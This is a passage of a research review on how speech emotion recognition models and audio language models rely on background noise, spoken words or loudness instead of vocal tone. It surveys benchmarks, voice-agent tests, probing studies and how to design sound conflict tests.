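Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, examined the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without the disease describe a picture. Nobody appeared in both the training and test data. The researchers removed all the speech, joined the silences together and trained wav2vec 2.0 on those alone. The model detected Alzheimer's with 98.9% accuracy. About 63% of the participants had the disease, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would have scored far lower. With silences from a Mandarin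 corpus and from two cleaned-up collections of Pitt recordings, accuracy was only 57% to 61%.

The background noise evidently differed between patients and healthy participants. When Liu and colleagues removed steady noise and equalised the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings. The same cleaning hardly changed the result for full Mandarin recordings, which suggests it left the useful parts of the speech intact.

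In September 2026, Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, extended the test to five more corpora, again with new speakers in the test set. They scored each classifier with a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes according to their size and runs from 0 to 1. With wav2vec 2.0 vectors, the results were:

| Corpus | What the classifier predicts | Speakers | Full recording | Non-speech parts |
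|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a motor speech disorder | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

These results are weaker evidence than those from the Pitt corpus. Each test set held about 20% of the speakers, or only three people for TORGO and seven for MDVR-KCL. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of the participants are not depressed, so a model that always predicted "not depressed" would score about 0.66, not far below 0.74. UCLASS has no healthy speakers, so its result shows that background sound can reveal the recording site, not that it reveals a diagnosis.

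TORGO remains suspect despite its size. Loudness features contributed most to the predictions on this dataset, and loudness depends partly on the distance to the microphone. But when Jouaiti and Ma equalised the volume, classification of the non-speech parts still scored 0.92, so something besides overall loudness must also have distinguished the recordings.

The same control is easy to apply to an emotion corpus. The tester removes the speech, trains a classifier on what remains and compares its average recall with chance. Someone should listen to the remaining audio first, because speech-detection software may class sighs, sobs and laughter as non-speech, and these are real evidence of emotion. Pause length can be evidence too, so every sample should have the same duration.

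A score above chance shows that the background contains clues, but not that a model trained on whole clips uses them. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this by training a model only on the participants' speech and then testing it on only the interviewer's voice. It still identified the patients' recordings 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin corpus. Interviewers may speak differently to patients, which could explain part of the result. Testing on silence avoids this problem, so for emotion, a tester can train a model on complete clips and test it on the silent parts of new ones. If it still tells angry recordings from calm ones, it has learned something about the recordings that is unrelated to the voice.

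## Setting the words against the tone of voice

A model that receives only audio can still judge an emotion by what the speaker says. If it answers "happy" whenever it hears "I'm so happy", whatever the tone, it is relying on lexical cues, the evidence that a transcript would preserve. This lexical shortcut differs from an acoustic stereotype, which ties an emotion to its typical sound. A model can have either or both. Every speaker in these invented recordings is angry:

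| Recording | Model that uses only words | Model that uses only loudness | Model that uses words, or loudness if the words are neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you so much", shouted | missed | found | missed |
| "I hate you", in a level voice | found | missed | found |
| "Kids are talking by the door", shouted | missed | found | found |
| "Kids are talking by the door", in a level voice | missed | missed | missed |

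Cue-conflict tests mostly use recordings in which the words and the tone of voice suggest different emotions. These tests can reveal that a model relies on words, but a model that relies on loudness passes them easily, so a good score doesn't rule out an acoustic stereotype.

Like loudness, the words are real evidence of emotion. But a model that relies only on the words will misread sarcasm, forced politeness and people who are upset while talking about something ordinary.

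### How speech encoders learned to use the words

For years, systems that took only audio predicted arousal well and valence badly. In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023), Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained seven versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on MSP-Podcast. The best valence predictions had a concordance correlation of 0.64 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.38 for an earlier system. The correlation for arousal stayed at about 0.75.

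The researchers suspected that the gain came from the words, so they had a speech synthesiser read transcripts of the test clips and compared the models' predictions for the synthetic speech with the ratings of the original recordings. The synthetic voice has none of the original speaker's tone, so the predictions can match the ratings only through the words or any expression the synthesiser adds to suit them. The models that did best on the original recordings also did best on the synthetic ones. When the researchers froze the pretrained layers and trained only a small output network, the correlation on synthetic speech dropped almost to zero. The models had therefore learned to use the words while training on emotion labels.

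Wagner and colleagues also gave the models text features from BERT. These helped the encoders pretrained on several languages, which had predicted valence poorly. The two strongest models did not improve, apparently because they had already extracted most of the text's useful information from the audio.

Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Speech Emotion Recognition Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect of the words more directly. Their suite of 2,029 tests includes synthetic sentences with negative, neutral or positive content, all spoken neutrally. They ran it on the same seven encoders and on a baseline network without pretraining. The middle columns below give the change in average predicted valence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last gives the average concordance correlation for valence on ordinary test sets:

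| Model and pretraining data | Negative words | Positive words | Valence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large, varied English speech | −0.12 | +0.13 | 0.50 |
| HuBERT large, English audiobooks | −0.12 | +0.12 | 0.49 |
| HuBERT base, English audiobooks | −0.09 | +0.11 | 0.40 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, English audiobooks | −0.03 | +0.05 | 0.37 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, multilingual parliamentary speech | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0.36 |
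| wav2vec 2.0 large, English audiobooks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, varied multilingual speech | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Baseline, no pretraining | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The models most influenced by the words are also the best at predicting valence. The top model's valence predictions differ by 0.25 between negative and positive words, which is 1.5 points on the original raters' seven-point scale. Two encoders that the words did not influence still scored 0.30 and 0.32 on valence, so models can learn something about it from other evidence, presumably the voice.

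For anyone reusing this suite, the shifts in a model's predictions are more informative than the pass rate. Derington and colleagues designed the pass criterion to check fairness between languages, so a model passes if the words shift its predictions equally in every language, even if the shift is large. All eight models passed more than 90% of these tests.

Pretraining on transcribed speech can also make a model favour the words over the tone of voice. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), adding recordings of single words with their transcriptions to an audio model's training data raised its accuracy at spotting keywords by 76 points but lowered its accuracy on RAVDESS emotions from 35% to 21%. A short round of training on CREMA-D, where the actors say the same few sentences in every emotion, then raised emotion accuracy to 54% and lowered keyword accuracy by about six points.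 The model could evidently represent both kinds of information, but training on the word recordings did not require it to retain tone.

### Four pairings of words and voice

Audio language models build on language models that learned from text, so they have even more reason to favour the words. In October 2025, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, introduced LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions drawn from existing corpora. It has four conditions:

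- Neutral words in an emotional voice, from acted corpora such as RAVDESS and CREMA-D.
- Words and voice that express the same emotion, from corpora such as IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast.
- Words and voice in conflict, from sarcastic lines in television shows.
- Sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs, from IEMOCAP.

The researchers tested six models, one of them on text alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall average. When it received only audio, its accuracy was:

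| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Guessing evenly | Its own answers, shuffled | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 34.9% | 12.5% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 37.6% | 6.7% | 16.9% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 36.9% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| No words | 15.7% | 12.5% | 9.3% | 32.6% |

The last three columns are different versions of chance. Guessing evenly means choosing each permitted emotion equally often. The shuffled baseline keeps the model's preference for certain answers but assigns them to clips at random. If the model gives answer i with frequency p and that emotion is correct with frequency q, the expected accuracy is

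$$\text{shuffled accuracy} = \sum_i p_i\,q_i$$

Suppose ridicule is the correct label for 40% of clips and anger for 20%. A model that outputs "ridicule" 70% of the time and "anger" 30%, regardless of the audio, would be right on 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 34% of clips. A model that always outputs "ridicule" would be right on 40%.

When the words and tone of voice conflicted, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below the 39.0% that comes from always choosing the most common label. However, it was not given the label frequencies, and it scored 14 points higher than its own answers did when shuffled, so it did get some information from the clips. The conflict condition has only 381 questions, so a gap of two points could easily be chance.

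The models' many "neutral" answers could reflect either reliance on the words or poor recognition of tone. When neutral sentences were spoken angrily, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 40% of the clips angry and 43% neutral. The neutral words may have overridden the angry voice, but the model also answered "neutral" for most of the wordless sounds. A model that recognises tone poorly and defaults to "neutral" would produce both results.

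Adding a written transcript gives better evidence. When Qwen2.5-Omni received the transcript of a neutral sentence along with the audio, its overall accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, and the share of angry clips it recognised fell from 38% to 11%. The recordings had not changed, so the extra emphasis on the words must have caused the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, however, rose from 34.9% to 41.7% with the transcript.

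Gemini 2.5 Pro also called 44% of the surprised clips happy and only 8% surprised. Neutral words can't explain that confusion. It would fit an acoustic stereotype that an energetic, pleasant-sounding voice means happiness, so this model may use both shortcuts.

Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that the models "transcribe" more than they listen, but their conflict condition supports this less well than their other conditions. When someone says "You're right, the party's fantastic" in an angry voice, a model that followed only the words would answer "happiness" or "excitement". In one published example, a model did answer "excitement", but most answers to the sarcastic clips were "ridicule" or "frustration". This suggests that the models detected the sarcasm but could not identify the emotion behind it. They may have detected it from the wording, since the speaker goes on to say that hearing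 about the party "never gets old".

In one example from the wordless condition, the audio was a laugh labelled "excitement", but the question asked what emotion the literal meaning of the statement conveyed. The model answered "happiness", which counted as wrong. The score of 15.7% may therefore partly reflect questions unsuited to wordless audio and closely related labels.

The benchmark has no human results to show how hard the clips are. In RAVDESS, which supplied some of the neutral sentences, Livingstone and Russo's listeners recognised the emotion about 60% of the time. This suggests that people would score well above 34.9%, though the other corpora could be harder.

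### The same sentences in four voices

A better-controlled test varies the words and the voice independently. For *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.5 write 104 sentences with angry, happy, sad or neutral content. Some of the emotional sentences name the emotion, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", and others only imply it. Three speech synthesisers each read every sentence in an angry, a happy, a sad and a neutral voice copied from reference recordings, producing the 1,248 clips of the EMIS dataset.

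The researchers gave the clips to four audio language models: Audio Flamingo 3, DeSTA2, Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN. They prompted the models to judge only the tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words. They then compared each answer with both the emotion in the voice and the emotion in the words.

Each sentence occurs once in every tone of voice, so a model that relies only on the words will be right about the voice exactly a quarter of the time. On one synthesiser's clips of sentences that named the emotion, Audio Flamingo 3's answers matched the words 100% of the time and the voice 25.0% of the time. A model that scores 25% on the voice may therefore be following the words perfectly rather than guessing.

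Across all four models, Corrêa and colleagues summarised the two relationships with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together. They counted how often each answer occurred with each emotion in the words, and compared those counts with the counts they would expect if the two were unrelated. The chi-squared statistic adds up the differences:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{3N}}$$

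N is the number of answers, here 4,978, and the 3 is one less than the number of emotions. V is 0 if the answers are unrelated to the emotion in the words and 1 if either one determines the other. V was 0.65 for the words and, by the same calculation, 0.08 for the voice.

These values are easier to picture as matching rates. If the four emotions and the four answers are equally common, and a model spreads its errors evenly, then a model that matches the label a fraction a of the time has

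$$V = \frac{4a-1}{3}$$

By this formula, 0.65 corresponds to matching the words about 74% of the time, and 0.08 to matching the voice about 31% of the time, where chance is 25%. Both relationships were statistically significant, but with nearly 5,000 answers even a tiny effect would be, so the difference in their size matters more than their significance.

The voices also conveyed emotion much less clearly than the words did. Forty people judged the emotion in a sample of the clips. They were right 39.4% of the time for the worst synthesiser, 58.1% for the second and 62.0% for the best, compared with 70.8% for real recordings. No model could be expected to reach a V near 1 for voices like these. The average human accuracy on the synthetic clips, about 53%, corresponds to a V of roughly 0.38, which is a fairer target. The models' V of 0.08 is still far below that.

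A classifier trained to recognise emotion from the voice also did better. It correctly identified the emotion in the voice on 46% to 53% of the clips, depending on the synthesiser and the type of sentence, and it outperformed people on the worst synthesiser's clips. It had an advantage because it was trained on the same corpus that supplied the reference voices. Still, its score shows that the synthetic speech contained evidence of emotion that the language models did not use.

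The models differed on the neutral sentences. Audio Flamingo 3 labelled 77% to 87% of them "neutral", as a model that follows the words would. Qwen2-Audio labelled only 7% to 12% of them "neutral", but it identified the emotion in the voice correctly for 21% to 27%. Since it followed neither the words nor the voice here, its errors when the two conflict cannot all come from relying on the words. It may also be bad at recognising tone.

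Corrêa and colleagues do not report how often their human listeners chose the emotion in the words. This matters because people cannot fully ignore words either. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, October 2026) reviews psychological studies that found that tone often outweighs meaning, but that listeners take in both automatically. A fair comparison would measure how much the words sway people and models on the same clips.

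### Neutral words as a control

A model that misses anger in "Thank you so much" may be following the kind words, or it may be unable to recognise that angry voice at all. Playing it the same voice with neutral words helps to separate these explanations. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, did this on a large scale. They used a speech synthesiser to copy the emotional voices of CREMA-D actors onto sentences from Reddit, and asked models for two answers: the emotion in the voice, and whether the words were positive, negative or neutral. The models got both answers right for this share of the angry voices:

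| Words spoken in an angry voice | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | GPT-audio-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 88% | 74% | 88% | 51% |
| Positive | 2% | 27% | 44% | 0% |
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Audio Flamingo 3 recognised anger far more often with positive words than with neutral ones, so it could detect anger in at least some of these voices. This is surprising because, if words interfered only by pointing to a different emotion, anger would be easier to recognise with neutral words. In most cases in the neutral row, the models' output was "neutral" for both questions. Neutral words can therefore pull a model towards "neutral", just as happy words can pull it towards "happy".

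These figures are lower than those for recognizing tone alone because they require two correct answers. A model that recognizes the anger and therefore labels the positive words negative also fails. Over the whole test set, the three open models identified the emotion in the voice 36% to 43% of the time and the sentiment of the words 67% to 78% of the time. GPT-audio-mini scored only 17% on the voice, partly because it failed to process 928 of the 5,879 clips. It was right on about 21% of the clips it did process, which is still close to guessing.

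Three people judged 150 of the clips, and their majority vote matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time. Two of the three had co-written the paper, though they did not see the labels. They scored well above the models, so the emotions in the synthetic voices were clear enough to recognise. After Chen, Ho and colleagues trained the three open models on similar clips with different actors and sentences, voice accuracy rose to between 75% and 78%. That is higher than the human score, so the models may have learned how this synthesiser renders each emotion, in addition to the cues that listeners hear. On recordings from LISTEN, the same training changed voice accuracy much less, by between −3.5 and +5.5 points.

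Classifiers built on speech encoders also do badly when words and tone conflict, but the reason may be different. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* introduces TWIN-SER, a set of 378 synthetic clips in Chinese and English. In one clip, a soldier facing a suicide mission tells his parents in a terrified voice that he loves them. Twelve people checked the clips and discarded those with a weak or ambiguous tone. A HuBERT classifier had an accuracy of 80.1% on a standard acted corpus but 32.9% on TWIN-SER. The paper attributes such drops to the conflict.

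But that classifier had trained on recordings from the acted corpus and had never encountered speech like TWIN-SER. A second set of results in the same paper provides a fairer comparison. Emo-Emilia was also new to the classifiers, and it contains no deliberate conflict:

| System | Emo-Emilia | TWIN-SER | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT classifier | 34.4% | 32.9% | −1.5 |
| WavLM classifier | 35.6% | 34.2% | −1.4 |
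| Whisper classifier | 50.5% | 47.3% | −3.2 |
| emotion2vec classifier | 52.8% | 31.5% | −21.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 69.6% | 32.5% | −37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 70.6% | 34.7% | −36.0 |

For the first three classifiers, nearly all the loss comes from moving to an unfamiliar corpus, and adding conflict between words and tone makes little difference. The two audio language models lose more than half their accuracy. We would expect this if they relied on a lexical shortcut, because words and tone usually agree in Emo-Emilia. But the comparison is imperfect, since the two corpora also differ in speakers, recording and language. Whisper scored highest on TWIN-SER among the existing systems, which is evidence against the paper's claim that it is strongly biased towards literal meaning.

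*When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) presents a similar benchmark called CASE. It seems to include the same scenarios as TWIN-SER, such as the soldier's message and a cold reply to an absurd decision, so results on the two benchmarks should not count as independent evidence.

### Conflict in existing recordings

Researchers designed all of these synthetic clips to contain a conflict, and conflicts this clear may be rare in ordinary speech. Jing and Laban instead looked for conflicts in three existing corpora: eNTERFACE'05 (scripted sentences that people act out), MELD (dialogue from the television series *Friends*), and CMU-MOSEI (unscripted opinions from online videos).

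Each recording has two positions in a three-dimensional space of valence, arousal and dominance, which is how much in control the speaker seems. The position for the words is the average of published ratings for each word in the transcript. The position for the voice comes from a wav2vec 2.0 model. All values run from −1 to 1. If the words are at (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) and the voice is at (−0.2, 0.5, 0.2), the straight-line distance d between them is √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.9.

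The researchers then fitted two overlapping bell curves to the distances in the training data, one for smaller distances and one for larger. The incongruence score is the probability that a recording belongs to the curve with the larger average:

$$p_{\text{incon}} = \frac{\pi_2\,N(d;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}{\pi_1\,N(d;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,N(d;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}$$

Here N is the height of a bell curve at distance d, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and π is the share of recordings that belong to it. Two people judged whether each of 180 eNTERFACE recordings was conflicting. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46), but their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the score.

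The voice model used for the score appears to be the one that Wagner and colleagues released, and the work on valence found that words strongly influence that model's valence predictions. The "voice" position therefore depends partly on the words, so the score will understate some real conflicts.

Jing and Laban tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 in June 2026, once with the transcript alone and once with the transcript and the audio. They then estimated how the odds of an error change when the incongruence score rises by one standard deviation, allowing for the emotion, the length of the recording and how typical the words and voice were. A ratio of 1 means no change:

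| Corpus | Transcript only | Transcript and audio |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| MELD | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 1.22 | 1.20 |

When models were given audio, conflict between the words and the tone of voice raised the odds of error in all three corpora, but the effects were modest. An odds ratio of 1.25 would raise a 10% error rate to about 12%, and a ratio of 1.15 would raise a 44% error rate to about 47%.

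Jing and Laban interpret this as the difficulty of combining two sources that disagree. Only the eNTERFACE results support that interpretation well. There, conflict raised the odds of error when the model received the audio and lowered them when it didn't. On MELD and CMU-MOSEI, adding the audio did not significantly change the effect of conflict. A conflicting voice can't affect a model that receives only the transcript, so on CMU-MOSEI the score must partly identify recordings that are difficult for some other reason. The model also gave no usable answer for about 15% of the CMU-MOSEI recordings, and when the researchers counted those as errors, the effect with audio disappeared. Two other audio language models showed no clear effect on either MELD or CMU-MOSEI.

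Conflict had the opposite effect on classifiers the researchers trained on the six position values from eNTERFACE. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 96%, and they did better on conflicting recordings than on the rest. Jing and Laban suggest that a large gap between words and voice makes the emotions easier to separate, and that the language models' problem is combining the raw evidence.

The design of eNTERFACE offers a simpler explanation. Its actors speak from a fixed set of sentences, each written for one emotion, and a simple classifier could identify the emotion perfectly from the transcripts. A sentence gets the same three word values whoever says it, so those values can identify the sentence. A trained classifier could learn which values go with which emotion and make little use of the voice. Conflict between the words and the tone would then not lower its accuracy, because it would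 be relying on the lexical shortcut. Holding out whole sentences from training, as Pepino and colleagues did with scripts, would test this.

### Building a sound conflict test

A good starting point is the fully crossed design of EMIS, in which every sentence occurs in every tone. The tester should report how often the answers match the voice and how often they match the words. Both rates are needed because a model can score 25% on the voice either by guessing or by always following the words.

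The neutral-word control shows how much of the failure comes from the words. If a model recognises 70% of angry voices with neutral words and 30% with happy words, the conflict lowers its recognition rate by 40 percentage points. If the figures are 30% and 28%, the model mostly has trouble with the voice. Neutral words can also pull answers towards "neutral", as the results of Chen, Ho and colleagues show. The tester should therefore repeat the control without "neutral" among the permitted answers, to check whether the model can tell an angry voice from a happy one.

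Listeners who did not help to make or select the clips should judge the same clips with the same instructions, and the tester should record how often they choose the emotion in the words. As with strong and weak expressions, the important measure is how much further the model's accuracy falls than people's. Some clips should come from human speakers, because a synthesiser may express an emotion weakly or in only one way.

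A voice-only classifier provides another reference by showing whether the recordings contain evidence that a machine can use. It should be trained on fixed sentences that actors repeat in every emotion, so that the words cannot help it, and its training speakers and corpus should differ from those in the test set. A transcript-only model should also be tested. On a fully crossed set, it will identify the emotion in the voice only at chance level, and a higher score would mean that the words and tone were not properly crossed.

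None of this shows why a model ignores the voice. It may fail to detect the emotion, or it may detect the emotion and disregard it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) argues that live voice assistants do the latter. Filtering the words out of the recording or flattening its tone can provide further evidence.

The results also go out of date quickly. The models in LISTEN and EMIS are from 2025 or earlier, and the most recent model in any of these studies is gpt-audio-1.5. Newer systems may weigh the voice differently, so testers should rerun the conflict test on the model they plan to use.

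A model could also learn to rely on the voice over the words in exaggerated, acted speech, yet still recognise anger only when it is shouted. Adding recordings of a level voice that listeners recognise as angry, some with neutral words and some with kind ones, would test whether the model relies on the words and whether it relies on shouting.

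## Telling an emotion the model cannot hear from one it ignores

When a crying caller insists that everything is fine and a voice assistant ends the call, the encoder may have lost the sound of crying, the model may have misinterpreted it, or the model may have detected distress but still based its response on the words. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) calls these failures of perception, interpretation and use. All three can produce the same response, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing.

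A tester can ask the model directly, train a simple classifier on its internal vectors, or alter those vectors and see whether the answer changes. Each method leaves something open:

| Method | What success leaves open | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Whether the model uses the emotion when nobody asks about it | Whether a different question would have worked |
| Train a classifier on the vectors | Whether the model ever uses what the classifier found | Whether the information is there in a more complex form |
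| Alter the vectors | Whether the model relied on them before the change | Whether the change was in the wrong place |

### Asking the model directly

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, published in June 2026, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou compared how four live voice systems acted on a call with what the systems reported about the caller's voice. The systems were Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. In separate calls, each system played a 911 dispatcher ringing back after a dropped call, a bank officer checking a transfer of $8,400, and a recruiter looking for volunteers. Each call had two versions with the same opening words, one in which the caller sounded calm or sincere and one in which the caller sounded tearful, frightened or sarcastic. A speech synthesiser produced the caller's voice, and GPT-5.5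 wrote the later lines without naming the emotion.

Each system handled each version five times. In the 60 calls with a crying, frightened or sarcastic caller, the systems acted on the words 59 times. They ended every call with the crying caller and signed up every sarcastic volunteer. In the one exception, GPT Realtime 2 did not approve a frightened caller's transfer.

The researchers then played each opening clip 20 times with a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this speaker sound distressed?" Three of the four systems reliably detected the emotion. The table gives the number of "yes" answers from the most accurate system and the least accurate one, with the emotional clip first and the calm or sincere one second. The last column is for a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received only the transcript:

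| Question | Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed? | 20 / 0 | 20 / 15 | 0 |
| Frightened? | 20 / 0 | 20 / 20 | 0 |
| Sarcastic? | 20 / 0 | 4 / 20 | 5 |

Without the calm clips, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash would seem to recognise fear perfectly. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) gives another example. Every audio language model it tested performed at chance when the words were neutral, and gpt-realtime answered "Pain" for 85% of the clips without pain.

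The 20 runs repeated a single recording, so they measure how consistent a system is on that clip, not how well it recognises distress in other voices. The question also names the emotion and directs the model to the voice, but an ordinary call includes no such prompt.

Two of the prompts may have encouraged the systems to rely on the caller's words. The dispatcher's prompt described "a short, routine callback", and the bank officer's described the call as the only way to verify the transfer. But the recruiter's prompt included an instruction to listen for whether a caller who agreed was actually willing, and all four systems still enrolled the sarcastic caller every time.

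### What instructions changed

Bartelds and his co-authors tried two additions to the prompts. The first was an instruction to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. On the bank call, this made GPT Realtime 2 escalate three of five frightened transfers, but also three of five calm ones. The other systems hardly changed.

The second addition also told the system not to act on the words alone if the tone suggested distress, pressure or insincerity. With it, Gemini escalated all five transfers when the caller sounded frightened, GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus escalated four each, and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash escalated two. Every system still approved four of the five transfers when the caller sounded calm. The instruction had little effect on the other calls. The systems mentioned the crying caller's distress more often but kept only one of 20 calls open. Only Gemini turned away a sarcastic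 volunteer, in one call out of five.

A system may detect fear in a caller's voice but have no rule for what to do about it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests this with VoxParity, 183 call scenarios in which the words stay the same but a change in the sound changes the correct action. Mangla ran 28 systems in September 2026 and estimates that, for the top four, perfect hearing would add 0.04 to a 0-to-1 score, while perfect decisions would add 0.28.

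Stating the rule helped. On emotional calls whose instructions omitted the rule, Google's gemini-3.7-flash acted correctly 40% of the time. This rose to 83% when Mangla added both the rule and a written description of the voice. However, the description came from the speech synthesiser's instructions, so it may have supplied details that the model had not detected in the audio.

Another of Mangla's experiments supports that possibility. He had the same system write a sentence about the caller's voice before acting. When it then acted on the caller's words rather than the voice, its sentence had often understated the emotion, such as calling a sobbing caller "stressed and weary". In 22 of 30 such cases, it had picked the right emotion from a list when asked separately. A system can therefore choose the right emotion from a list and still misjudge how strong that emotion is.

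### Naming, comparing and responding

A model can fail one kind of direct question and pass another. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, July 2026) tested audio language models on 150 clips with 48 possible emotion labels. The best model chose the correct label 22.7% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. When the models heard two clips and had to choose which expressed a given emotion more strongly, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 88.5% of the time.

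The high score on pairs shows that the model had information about emotion that the naming task did not reveal. Many of the 48 labels are close in meaning, and the naming task counts a near miss as a complete failure. But if the angrier clip in a pair is usually the louder one, a model can also do well on pairs by taking a shortcut and choosing the louder clip.

The benchmark, also called Real World Voice EQ Bench, comes from Hume AI, whose commercial model was one of the seven in EmoNet-Voice. According to Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, companies can use the same infrastructure for custom evaluations, so Hume has a commercial interest in showing that voice systems need such tests. None of the 15 voice agents in the benchmark's conversation tests is Hume's.

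For those agents, Ayllon and colleagues compared replies to a recording with replies to its transcript alone. People rated the replies from 1 to 5. On nine naturalistic scenarios, hearing the voice raised the ratings of four agents and lowered those of ten. On ten scripted scenarios, it raised the ratings of ten and lowered those of five. Nine agents' ratings rose on one set and fell on the other, while GPT Realtime 2's rose by 0.17 points on both.

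These reversals probably reflect noise as well as real differences. Each agent gave one reply per scenario and condition, and five of the 15 are pipelines that generally turn speech into text before a language model composes the reply. Still, the results suggest that access to a voice does not guarantee a better response.

### Training a classifier on the vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays fixed. For each vector h, it computes the probability of each emotion:

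$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights, W and b. If the probe can identify the emotions of new speakers, the vectors contain information correlated with those emotions. The model may never use that information, just as a speech encoder's vectors can identify a speaker without helping a classifier detect depression.

Peng and Nuchged's study is the strongest of this kind because it combines probes, the models' answers and interventions. They tested four audio language models on recordings in which actors say the same words in different emotions, so the words don't reveal the emotion. No test speaker appeared in the probes' training data. In three of the models, probes on the vectors that enter the language model identified four emotions with 69% to 72% accuracy on the VESUS corpus and 79% to 92% on CREMA-D and another acted corpus.

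As a control, the researchers trained the same probes on encoders with random weights. Accuracy fell by 28 to 35 points but stayed above the 25% expected from guessing. Even an untrained network probably passes on some differences in loudness. The drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of what the encoder learned than the probe's accuracy on the trained encoder.

To see how much of this information reached the answers, Peng and Nuchged measured average recall with the audio (a), with the transcript alone (b), and with the transcript plus a written statement of the emotion (r):

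$$\text{share used} = \frac{a-b}{r-b}$$

If recall is 25% from the transcript, 60% from the audio and 95% with the written statement, the share is 50%. They also applied each model's own output step to its later layers and calculated how often a clip of a given emotion scored higher for that emotion than a clip of another. Guessing would give 0.5. On VESUS, the results were:

| Model | Emotion in later layers | Share used | Researchers' diagnosis |
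|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.84 | 43% | Present but underused |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.81 | 59% | Present but underused |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.63 | 24% | Partly misinterpreted |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.56 | 16% | Not perceived |

Phi-4's encoder lost most of the information about emotion before it reached the language model, so some models do fail to detect emotion rather than ignoring it. Peng and Nuchged found underuse in seven of eleven combinations of model and task, so they call it the dominant pattern. But four of those seven involved telling questions from statements. They found underuse in three of the seven emotion combinations.

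The share used also exaggerates the problem. A written statement gives the model the answer, while a voice is only imperfect evidence, so even a model that made full use of the voice could score below 100%. Audio Flamingo 3 had an average recall of 57% on VESUS, compared with about 70% for a probe on its incoming vectors. That gap is much smaller than one would expect from "43% used", and the probe had the advantage of training on other actors from the same corpus.

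A probe's results also depend on which layer it reads. Chen, Ho and colleagues tested three open models on clips whose words and tone conflicted. They found that vocal emotion became harder to read in deeper layers, while the sentiment of the words became easier to read. Training on such clips helped most in the layers where vocal emotion had been hardest to read.

Training can also improve a model's use of information it already has. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026), training a model on emotion raised probe accuracy by 7.5% and task accuracy by 44.5%. The gap between vectors and answers also occurs outside emotion. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that language models' vectors contain more information about which words a speaker stresses than their answers to prompts do.

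### Altering the vectors

A probe's success shows that information is present, but, as *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, not that changing the vectors will change the output. That requires an intervention. Peng and Nuchged averaged a model's vectors for angry clips and for neutral clips, took the difference d, and added a multiple of it to the vector from which the model produces its answer:

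$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

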